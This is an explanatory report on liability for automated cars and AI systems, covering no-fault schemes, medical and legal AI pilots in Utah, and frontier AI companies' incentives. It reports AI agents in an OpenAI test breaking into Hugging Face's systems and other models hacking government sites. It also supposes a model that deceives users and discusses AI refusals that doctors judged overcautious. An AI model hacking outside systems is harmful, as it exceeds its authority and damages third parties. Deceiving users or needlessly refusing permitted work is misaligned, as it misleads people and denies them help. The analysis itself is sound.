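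Even that may be too low, because Pearl uses an average cost of $7,000 per injury, which covers mild and moderate injuries but leaves out the most serious 3%. On the other hand, for a year with sales of only 2.5 million cars, she still assumes as many crashes as a fully automated country would have. There would be far fewer automated cars in the early years, so the tax could start lower. It would probably be a small part of a new car's price, but nobody could set it accurately until the cars had a safety record.

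### Making the makers of all cars pay

Abraham and Rabin's plan charges the makers of automated cars, but not conventional ones, for accidents. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would charge both. Under the proposal in his article for the Cato Institute, the maker of any new car would pay the economic costs of crashes involving it, whether a person or a computer was driving. This would replace both lawsuits against drivers and product liability claims. Victims would probably receive nothing for pain and suffering.

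The plan removes the disadvantage described in the second premise. If economic losses are a third of the harm in the invented example, as they are in Walker Smith's figures, each accident would cost a maker $50,000. The machine's maker would then pay 4 cents a mile and a conventional car's maker would pay 20 cents, giving the safer machine a 16-cent advantage without any subsidy.

Walker Smith estimates the economic cost of crashes at about $18,500 for each new car sold at today's level of safety, and at about $3,700 for cars that reduced crash costs by 80%. On these rough figures, the charge would add almost $15,000 less to the price of the safer, automated car.

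Logue expects makers to work with insurers instead of adding the whole charge to the price. Insurers can now record a driver's braking, speed and mileage and set her premium accordingly. They have little reason to use this information fully today, because health insurers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of crashes. Makers might also lease more cars so they could take them back from drivers who are dangerous or stop paying for insurance.

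Older cars are a harder problem. If the law exempted cars already on the road, a driver could avoid an $18,500 charge by keeping an old one. Owners of light aircraft similarly kept flying old planes as new ones became more expensive. Logue asks whether higher minimum insurance for older cars would help, and how poorer families would afford a car at all.

In a later paper, *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue extends the idea to physical injuries from other AI systems, including medical systems and robots. He would make the companies that deploy these systems share the cost with those that make them.

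### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell argues that even strict liability for makers would not reduce accidents among automated cars. If two such cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, the accident costs society $50,000. Without liability, each owner bears half of that cost, and so has only half the incentive they should have to buy a safer car or travel less.

If each maker must instead pay for the harm its car does to the other owner, it recovers the money by charging its customers a fee per mile, which works out at $25,000 per accident. Each customer also receives $25,000 for her own loss, so she still bears $25,000 in total, as she did when nobody was liable.

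His solution is to have makers pay the damages to the state. Each customer then bears the full cost of the accident, $25,000 as her own loss and $25,000 through the mileage fee. More formally, let *N* be the number of times a year one car comes close enough to others to crash, *q* the chance that such an encounter becomes a crash, and *h* the loss to each car.

| Rule | Expected yearly cost to one car's owner |
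|---|---|
| No liability | *Nqh* |
| Strict liability of makers to the people harmed | *Nqh* |
| Strict liability of makers to the state | *2Nqh*, the full cost to society |

*N* matters because it depends on how far everybody travels. If one person drives 10,000 miles and another 15,000, they might have 50 encounters a year. If the first drives 10% further, they have 55, and the second person faces more risk without driving any further.

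This reasoning also applies to a crash between two automated cars under Abraham and Rabin's plan, since each maker compensates its own passengers. It depends on buyers knowing and caring how safe each car is. Abraham and Rabin doubt that buyers would, and if they are right, making the maker pay improves safety. Shavell's model also covers only collisions between two cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, neither its maker nor its owner bears the pedestrian's losses without liability, so making the maker pay has a clear effect in those accidents.

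The obvious objection is that the victim gets nothing from the maker. Shavell replies that people can buy their own insurance, which compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. But Abraham and Rabin note that Americans have too little insurance against long-term disability. Both sides in a crash would also save money by hiding it from the state, so Shavell would require the cars' electronic systems to report accidents.

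### One crash under the four schemes

A woman looking at her phone drives through a stop sign and hits an automated car. Medical bills and lost pay come to $200,000 for the car's passenger and $100,000 for the woman. She has $25,000 of liability insurance and no savings. The table leaves out small co-payments and the cost of running each scheme.

| Scheme | Passenger in the automated car | Driver of the conventional car | Automated car's maker pays |
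|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US law | $25,000, or more if she proves a defect | Nothing, unless she proves a defect | Nothing, unless someone proves a defect |
| Abraham and Rabin | $200,000 from the fund | Up to $100,000, depending on the option chosen | $200,000 to $300,000, through the fund |
| Pearl | $200,000 from the fund, or she can sue | Probably $100,000 from the fund | Nothing beyond the sales tax |
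| Logue | $200,000 from a maker | $100,000 from a maker | $200,000 |
| Shavell | Her own insurance | Her own insurance | $100,000, to the state |

Logue does not specify how two makers would divide the cost of a crash, so the table assumes that each pays for the people in its own car. The last row assumes that Shavell's rule would extend to a conventional car, so the careless driver would owe the state $200,000, which she could not pay without far more insurance.

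If the automated car had driven through the stop sign instead, the ordinary-law row would change most, because the maker would probably owe damages to both people. The payments under Logue's and Shavell's rules would stay the same. Because fault doesn't affect these payments, a safe car costs its maker less only by having fewer crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes includes crashes that other people caused, so it would do well under these rules.

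It also matters which manufacturers a scheme charges. For this crash, Abraham and Rabin's plan would make the automated car's maker pay at least $200,000, even though a human driver caused the accident, and would charge the maker of her car nothing. Logue's plan would charge the automated car's maker just as much, but it would also charge makers of conventional cars, who would pay more overall because their cars have more crashes.

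### Whether no-fault makes people less careful

Critics of no-fault schemes worry that people who no longer pay for harming others will take less care. Most of the evidence comes from American motor insurance. Twelve states had no-fault rules when Abraham and Rabin wrote. Under these rules, an injured person claims from her own insurer and can sue a careless driver only if her losses or injuries exceed a threshold.

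In 2001 the economists Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found that states with no-fault insurance had higher rates of fatal accidents. In 2004 Cohen and Dehejia, who studied the years from 1970 to 1998, concluded that no-fault laws had increased traffic deaths. But David Loughran of RAND found that no-fault insurance had no significant effect on fatal accidents or on accidents in general.

The effect of no-fault laws on road deaths is hard to measure because states choose their own insurance rules, and those that chose no-fault may have differed in other ways that affect deaths. The laws also kept the right to sue in the most serious cases, so any increase in deaths they caused would have to come from people driving less carefully in general, not from an exemption for killing someone. That is possible because drivers don't know beforehand how bad a crash will be.

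Even if no-fault insurance makes drivers careless, it may not have the same effect on makers. Motor no-fault reduces what a careless driver's insurer pays, whereas enterprise responsibility increases the number of accidents a maker pays for. A company can also calculate what a software fault will cost it across thousands of cars, while a driver seldom considers next year's premium when deciding whether to answer her phone. Pearl's flat tax is closer to motor no-fault, because what a maker pays doesn't depend on how often its cars crash.

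The evidence is more relevant to the human drivers who would share the road with automated cars. If passengers in an automated car could no longer sue a careless driver, that driver would have one less financial reason to avoid hitting it. Abraham and Rabin think liability has only a modest effect on drivers today, because insurance pays and victims almost never try to collect from drivers personally. If they are right, little would change, but Cummins, Phillips and Weiss's result suggests the effect might not be negligible.

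### Britain, China and the United States

Britain already has a limited form of no-fault compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, including the vehicle's occupants. Those people do not have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone legally responsible, such as the maker. The insurer can refuse or reduce payment to an owner who altered the software without permission or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

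The Act makes compensation easier to obtain, but ordinary law still determines how much the manufacturer ultimately pays. The manufacturer might still pay more as a result of the Act, because an insurer can afford software experts and may have many claims over the same design, while an injured person suing alone would often give up.

British makers also compete with human drivers who pay more of the damages they owe. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain has no upper limit for injuries to other people. In the stop-sign crash, the passenger could collect the full $200,000 from the careless driver's insurer, while an American passenger might collect $25,000. Replacing that driver with a machine therefore adds less to the liability bill in Britain than in the United States.

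China is considering its first national rules for automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that legislators began discussing a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August. Under the draft, if a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for dealing with the violation. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the company could avoid responsibility by proving that the violation had nothing to do with the technology. The legislature invited public comments until 26 September.

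Responsibility for a traffic violation is separate from liability for injuries. The draft requires automated vehicles to carry compulsory insurance and leaves the details to the government. Above the insurance limit, the general rules for motor vehicles would apply. Under those rules, when two cars collide, the side at fault pays. If a blameless car hits a pedestrian or cyclist who was at fault, the car's side pays no more than 10% of the loss. Manufacturers also remain liable for defective products.

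These rules do not settle who is at fault when the victim of a driverless car's mistake seeks compensation. Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*) that the provisions do not fully cover civil compensation or product liability. He was also concerned about crashes that happen as control passes between car and driver, and about manufacturers switching off the system or tampering with its data to avoid blame. If a rule applies only while the car is driving itself, the manufacturer has a reason to dispute whether it was doing so when it crashed.

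In the United States, recent measures have mostly covered permits and traffic rules, leaving compensation to ordinary lawsuits. California's July 2026 rule, which lets police cite the manufacturer, resembles the Chinese draft. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially.

The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* mentions two congressional bills to regulate self-driving cars and describes liability as a "sorting tool" for regulators. The idea has some merit, since accepting responsibility for every crash costs a company less if its cars are safe. Under existing federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit.

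### The case for keeping ordinary lawsuits

Trial lawyers and consumer groups generally want to preserve the right to sue. The lawyers have a financial interest, since they usually earn a share of what their clients win, but their arguments deserve attention because victims would give up a valuable right.

Critics of no-fault compensation, including critics of the vaccine fund, argue that it gives claimants no reason to look for missing evidence the way the plaintiffs in the Florida case did for Tesla's crash data. Abraham and Rabin's exception for punitive damages would preserve some incentive to look, but suing would be worthwhile only for a victim who already suspected serious wrongdoing. Pearl would have the regulator collect the data instead, but the regulator would have to notice what a company had left out.

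Limits on payment are another concern. The Florida jury set compensatory damages at $129 million for one death and one severe injury. If an automated car had caused the same injuries under Abraham and Rabin's plan, the family of the woman who died could have received at most $1 million, and the survivor his medical costs plus up to $1.5 million. The jury's figure is exceptional, and most people with smaller injuries would do better under the plan than in court. But the people with the worst injuries would lose the most, and a legislature may neglect to raise the limits, as Congress has with the vaccine fund.

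No-fault schemes can also become as contentious as the lawsuits they replace. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that hearings in other American schemes have become adversarial. They expect fewer disputes in theirs because most claims would require little judgment. If Bublick is right about snow and badly designed roads, some of the disputes they expect to avoid would still arise.

Johnson (2021) argues in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* that Congress should not block lawsuits just because makers expect a flood of them. He accepts that automated vehicles could make roads safer overall, but warns that the remaining risks may fall unequally. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi, for instance, faces the danger without getting the convenience. Waymo expanded to five metropolitan areas while people could still sue it, which supports his doubt that makers need such protection.

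Consumer groups also object to contracts that take away the right to sue. Abraham and Rabin cite a 2016 report that passengers in Uber's self-driving cars in Pittsburgh had to waive that right, even for injuries caused by negligence. Such a waiver gives the passenger nothing in return, whereas a no-fault scheme at least guarantees her some compensation.

Ordinary lawsuits do little for people whose injuries are too minor to justify hiring a software expert. A fund could pay them within months. Pearl's plan would help people with minor injuries without taking away a badly injured person's right to a jury trial, but it would leave manufacturers exposed to the large verdicts they fear most.

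## AI models that do the work of doctors and lawyers

Most people seriously injured by another driver's mistake can at least claim against that driver's insurance, but patients injured by a careless doctor rarely claim anything. Replacing doctors' errors with one company's errors could therefore raise the liability bill by much more than replacing drivers' errors does, if the company has to pay.

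### How rarely doctors pay for negligent injuries

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. They judged that medical care had injured 3.7% of the patients, and that negligence had caused just over a quarter of those injuries. For *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio and colleagues then searched the state's malpractice claims for the same patients. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 had filed a claim, which is about 1.5% when the sample is weighted to represent the whole state.

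*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) repeated the analysis with hospital records from 1992 and found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. Studdert's team later studied closed malpractice claims and found that patients injured by an error received money 73% of the time. If 3% of negligently injured patients claim and 73% of those succeed, doctors and their insurers pay for about 2% of negligent injuries.

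That figure combines different places and decades, and it covers only hospitals. Doctors also pay some claims that involve no negligence. New York had one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, many more than the 1.5% would suggest, because in most claims the reviewers saw no negligent injury in the patient's records.

Even so, doctors pay for very few of the injuries their negligence causes. Suppose a company had to pay for 20% of the negligent injuries its model caused, while doctors pay for 2%, and each payment was the same size. By the earlier formula, the model would have to be ten times safer than the doctors for the company to pay no more than they do.

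### One model in place of many advisers

There are reasons to expect the share of injured people who bring claims to rise. A doctor's spoken advice may leave one line in her notes, and many injured patients never learn that anyone made a mistake. A chatbot's user usually has the whole conversation on her phone.

Errors also repeat. In an invented example, 1,000 doctors each have ten patients who take a certain pair of drugs, and 5% of the doctors don't know that the drugs interact. About 500 patients get bad advice from 50 doctors, and a lawyer would have to find each case separately. A model that doesn't know about the interaction could give bad advice to all 10,000 patients until its maker corrects it. One lawyer could then demand every conversation about those two drugs, from one company that can afford to pay. A model that does know gives good advice to everyone, including the 500. (Real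 models are less consistent than this, because their answers vary with the wording of the question.)

The patient would still have to show that she followed the advice and that it injured her, which is hard for someone who was already ill.

### What keeps liability on the professional

For now, the first premise is mostly false in medicine. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, says that in most US states doctors and hospitals remain liable when an AI tool they use goes wrong. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes him describing a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be liable for more independent systems.

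A company whose AI model does the work of doctors or lawyers may not be liable for the model's errors. It can require its customers to accept the risk, or say in its terms that it offers information and not advice. Human review may also shift liability away from the company. If a doctor must approve each recommendation, she has the last chance to stop a mistake, and she has a licence and malpractice insurance.

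The third reason is that a chatbot's answer may not count as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. The case was brought by two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only over defects in the app, not over the ideas it expressed. Wrong medical advice could be classed as either. The new EU directive is clearer about software, but how it applies to information is also open to argument.

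Scientific American's *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* argues that doctors will avoid AI if they alone are liable for errors they could not have detected. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, is lobbying for legislation to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use, and to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. It also wants hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be liable for its errors. The AMA represents doctors, who would save money under this plan. If legislatures adopted it, the first premise would become much more accurate.

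### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less harshly if he accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave him no similar protection.

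In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and varied what they told participants about the AI.

| Brain bleed story | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
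| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned that it rarely misses one | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned that it often raises false alarms | 49% |

The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, but the rise to 73% is too large for that. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that researchers had again found that doctors who overrule AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

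Buying the AI can lower a hospital's legal risk, even though patients are more likely to win when a radiologist has rejected the AI's warning. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss 100 bleeds, and all 100 patients sue. At a 56% win rate, they win 56 cases. Now suppose the AI finds 60 of those bleeds and the radiologists accept 50 of the findings. They still miss 50 bleeds, 10 that the AI flagged and 40 that it also missed. If all 50 of those patients sue, they win about 27 cases at the rates in the table.

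The experiments suggest that liability will encourage doctors to use AI and to agree with it, perhaps even when they have good reason to disagree. A radiologist who orders another scan after every false alarm protects himself but puts patients through unnecessary scans. The results are less informative about AI companies, since participants judged only the doctor.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing what happens as AI gradually takes over prescription renewals from doctors. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that want to try a new use of AI. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI can't start a new treatment or change a dose, and it can't renew controlled substances, injectable drugs or drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

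To renew a prescription through Doctronic's system, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides have signed, sets out the review stages. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price at $4 a renewal.

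In October a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

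| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every prescription | Next 1,000 patients | A stage covering 500 patients |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Weekly |

Doctronic's founders have described a stricter first stage, with 250 reviews for each category of drug, as Fortune (2026) reported.

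In the first stage a doctor approves every prescription, so an injured patient could sue both her and the company. In the last stage at least nine in ten of Doctronic's renewals will go out without a doctor having seen them, so the company will be the obvious defendant. The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, but it has not taken away anyone's right to sue.

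Doctronic tried to limit its liability through its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which reviewed the company's pilot, found one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet the company was telling journalists that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI and that the AI would meet the same legal standard as a doctor. "We will take the risk," a co-founder said, according to IT Brief UK. If the terms had held up in court, an insurer would have had little to pay.

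The state proposed in May that Doctronic remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. It was stricter with Nolla from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla launched despite this restriction, which counts against the fourth premise, though acne creams seldom cause serious injury.

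The drugs Doctronic renews are riskier, and it charges only $4 a renewal. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a $400,000 payment, liability would use up the whole $4. At one in a million, it would cost 40 cents a renewal. Insurance can spread that cost over time but can't remove it. Applicants to the state's programme must supply their insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, goes further. It would license AI as a type of healthcare provider and require cover equivalent to a doctor's.

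Regulation and caution about safety have slowed the Utah pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because doctors were still checking every prescription renewal. After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

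The first five months of results are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second often did not, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. These were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review. (The company's better-known figure of 99.2% agreement comes from a study of treatment plans in urgent care, not from renewals.)

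The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. When it declined for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. If that rate applied to all the cases it declined, it would have been too cautious with about 9% of all patients.

### Legal advice from companies that may be unable to pay

A company that sells AI legal help may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) point out in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that many of these sellers are young companies with few assets and thousands of customers. Suppose a start-up worth $2 million misstates a filing deadline and costs 5,000 customers $1,000 each. It owes $5 million but can pay only $2 million, so it is judgment-proof. Many such companies also disclaim liability, and their customers, who came to them because they could not afford a lawyer, will find it hard to sue.

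Amir and colleagues describe a man, Joe, whose airline owes him $50 for a cancelled flight. A lawyer would charge $500, so without AI he would probably give up. An AI adviser charges $10. If it gives him a 60% chance of winning, he gains $20 on average after paying the fee, even though its advice is far from perfect.

The danger is a rare, expensive mistake. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief full of invented cases. If using his adviser gave Joe even a 1% chance of such a penalty, he would lose $80 on average and probably wouldn't know it.

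Requiring a lawyer to check every answer would bring back much of the $500 fee. Amir and colleagues prefer insurance, with fixed procedures for compensation and premiums that rise when a service makes more mistakes. Each customer would pay a little to compensate the few who are harmed. But insurers have been trying to exclude correlated losses, such as those from a wrong deadline that affects every customer at once.

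The fourth premise is reversed for a judgment-proof company, which can't pay all the damages it may owe. Such a company enters the market too readily, while a rich company with a better model has more to lose and may stay out. Liability could then lower the quality of the advice people get, although the cause would be that some sellers pay too little for the harm they do.

### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

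In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. According to *AI and Liability* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), Google argued that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

A search engine that lists links mostly passes on other people's mistakes, and those people are responsible for them. When it summarizes the pages instead, the mistakes become those of one company, as the first premise describes. Warning users did not prevent this. The ruling may be overturned, however, and a court might treat a false statement about someone differently from bad advice that injures a reader.

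Schneier welcomes the result. A company is liable for what its human writers publish, and he argues that exempting AI would reward companies for replacing those writers. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries. Assuming that every search produces a summary, he calculates that 16,000 a second are wrong. He accepts that most errors are harmless, but one summary falsely called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, and MacIsaac is suing Google.

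### Refusing, hedging and referring

A company worried about such claims can make its model refuse a question, add a warning, or send the user to a professional. It can also buy insurance. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes cover for companies whose chatbots perform significantly worse than expected.

AI companies have a reason to make their models refuse questions, because liability is one-sided. A user injured by an answer may sue, but a user injured because a refusal kept her from learning that her symptoms were urgent is very unlikely to have a claim. A model that helps 1,000 people for each one it harms can therefore still lose money for its maker, unless users pay enough to cover the liability for that harm.

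Yet the evidence suggests that companies have become less cautious. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put the same medical questions to successive models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. This doesn't show that the models refuse fewer questions, and liability might still have kept them more cautious than they would otherwise have been. But if fear of lawsuits were the main influence, companies should have dropped other precautions before a one-sentence warning that is easy to include.

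Companies have relied more on contracts. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from using its models for tailored legal or medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. The company said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. The model went on answering, but OpenAI could use the rule to argue that the user was responsible.

When a model refuses, liability is hard to separate from other causes. A company may want to avoid harming people or attracting bad publicity. Many American states restrict the practice of medicine and law to licensed people, so advice can be illegal even if it injures nobody. A referral can also bring in more money. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, almost ten times the price of a prescription renewal.

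### What the user would have done instead

Whether refusing to renew a prescription protects patients depends on how many of them then go without the medicine. Suppose that mistaken renewals harm one patient in 10,000, and that going without the medicine harms one in 500. Refusing everyone does less harm only if fewer than one in 20 patients go without, even if doctors treat all the others perfectly.

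The number could well be higher in Utah. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults there have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of those people stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, and an AI would help only some of them.

According to the memorandum, doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can supply up to 30 days of some medicines without asking a doctor. The state compared the AI with these practices when it decided not to make Doctronic obtain every patient's full medical record. It acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the customer, while the AI sees only what the customer types and a list of past prescriptions.

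Someone with a regular doctor loses little more than a few days and a phone call after a refusal, and Joe loses his $50. Someone with neither a doctor nor a lawyer may turn to another chatbot, perhaps a worse one from a company that could never compensate her. The Utah pilots could show how many patients would otherwise have gone without treatment. But about three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the state had left most of the measurements of benefits for the later stages.

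## Safety incentives at frontier AI companies

An AI that renews prescriptions takes over work that doctors and pharmacists already did, so its mistakes replace theirs, but AI companies can also cause harm that replaces no human error. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI would otherwise have done so. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 took part in the break-in.

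According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI companies have disclosed several incidents in which their most capable models hacked outside systems, including government websites.

### Three kinds of harm

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, can cause three kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | Who would have done the harm otherwise | What victims could collect |
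|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement errors | An AI renews a prescription it should have refused | A doctor or pharmacist | Full damages, if they can prove a claim |
| New harms with identifiable victims | Agents break into a company's computers | Nobody | Full damages, if they can prove a claim |
| Catastrophes that cost more than the company owns | A model helps someone to start a pandemic | Probably nobody | A small part of their losses |

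The five-premise argument is about replacement errors, which are a machine's errors in work where people would make mistakes again if the machine were withdrawn. It does not fit the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, because keeping the agents switched off would have injured nobody at Hugging Face.

The categories overlap in practice. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails might have written less convincing ones without it, so only some of the harm is new. One model can also cause all three kinds of harm, since the knowledge of biology that makes it good at giving medical advice may also make it useful to someone planning an attack. Because the useful product and the dangerous one are the same model, the company has to decide whether to release it at all, and with what restrictions.

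### Two products with the same liability bill

Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets is strictly liable for everything its models do. It sells a medical adviser that causes $1 billion of harm a year, where doctors would have caused $5 billion. It also runs a research model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Expected amounts per year (invented) | Medical adviser | Research model |
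|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Harm prevented | $5 billion | None |
| Damages the company pays | $1 billion | $1 billion |

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it would pay the same amount for any disaster whose harm exceeds its assets. If a company with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The company's expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the victims bear the other $9 billion.

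If the medical adviser earns $600 million a year before liability, the company loses money on it and withdraws it. Patients go back to their doctors and suffer $4 billion more harm. If the research model earns $2 billion, the company keeps running it. The same rule has then deterred a product that made people safer and allowed one that might kill a great many people.

Liability also gives the company too little reason to make the research model safer. A precaution that costs $3 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe would be worth $5 billion a year to society. It would save the company only $500 million a year in expected damages, so liability alone would not justify the expense. A rich company can therefore be judgment-proof, like the driver with $25,000 of insurance. The example slightly overstates the incentive, because the company's shares would probably collapse after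 a catastrophe and leave less than $100 billion for the victims.

Raising or lowering liability across the board does not help. Lower damages would save the medical adviser but give the research model's developer even less reason for caution. Higher damages would make the medical adviser's position worse without increasing what victims of the catastrophe could collect.

Companies have other reasons to avoid catastrophes, since their executives and employees would be among the victims. But executives may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a company that expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

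### What a company can change

A company that worries about liability can respond in several ways:

- **Testing.** It can look for dangerous behaviour before customers find it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so testing needs precautions of its own.
- **Release timing.** It can hold a model back until its safeguards improve. This does nothing about harm from models that the company uses internally.
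- **Access limits.** It can offer a model with strong hacking skills only to customers it has checked.
- **Refusals.** It can make the model decline risky requests, though refusing medical questions can leave some patients without help.
- **Insurance.** It can buy cover, and an insurer might demand precautions in return. Insurers are currently trying to exclude many AI losses.
- **Research on risks.** It can study how its models fail, and decide how much of what it learns to write down.

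A company's safety records can become evidence against it. Suppose a safety team finds that a model sometimes deceives its users, and nobody knows how to stop it. If the company releases the model and someone is hurt, the team's report will be the plaintiff's best evidence for punitive damages. If the team had never tested for deception, the plaintiff would have to argue that it should have.

Records can also help the company. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Without such records, a company would find it hard to show that it had been careful.

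Under negligence, a company may avoid paying if it did not know about a fault and had no reason to know, which can discourage it from looking. Under strict liability, it pays ordinary damages whether or not it knew, so it gains by finding every fault it can fix. Punitive damages for known risks bring back some of the incentive not to look, particularly for faults that nobody can fix yet.

One remedy is to keep certain safety research out of court. Most American states already do this for hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors, so that doctors will speak frankly. This deprives victims of evidence, which is also the complaint about the vaccine programme. Another remedy is to require the research by law, so that a company can't protect itself by avoiding it.

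### What American law already covers

Ordinary tort law already applies to AI companies. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the research institute RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers face significant legal risk if they fail to take adequate precautions. A developer may add substantially to that risk by skipping the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and safeguards against misuse. Better practices at one company can therefore raise the standard of care for its competitors.

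The RAND primer also stresses that nobody knows how courts will treat a developer whose customer misuses a model, and that different states may reach very different answers. Two years later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that there were still few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be.

Break-ins by AI agents expose two gaps in the law. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that nobody might be liable if an agent did something that would be criminal in a person. In civil law, American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when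 the victim has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. A company that spends $5 million cleaning up after a break-in might therefore struggle to recover it.

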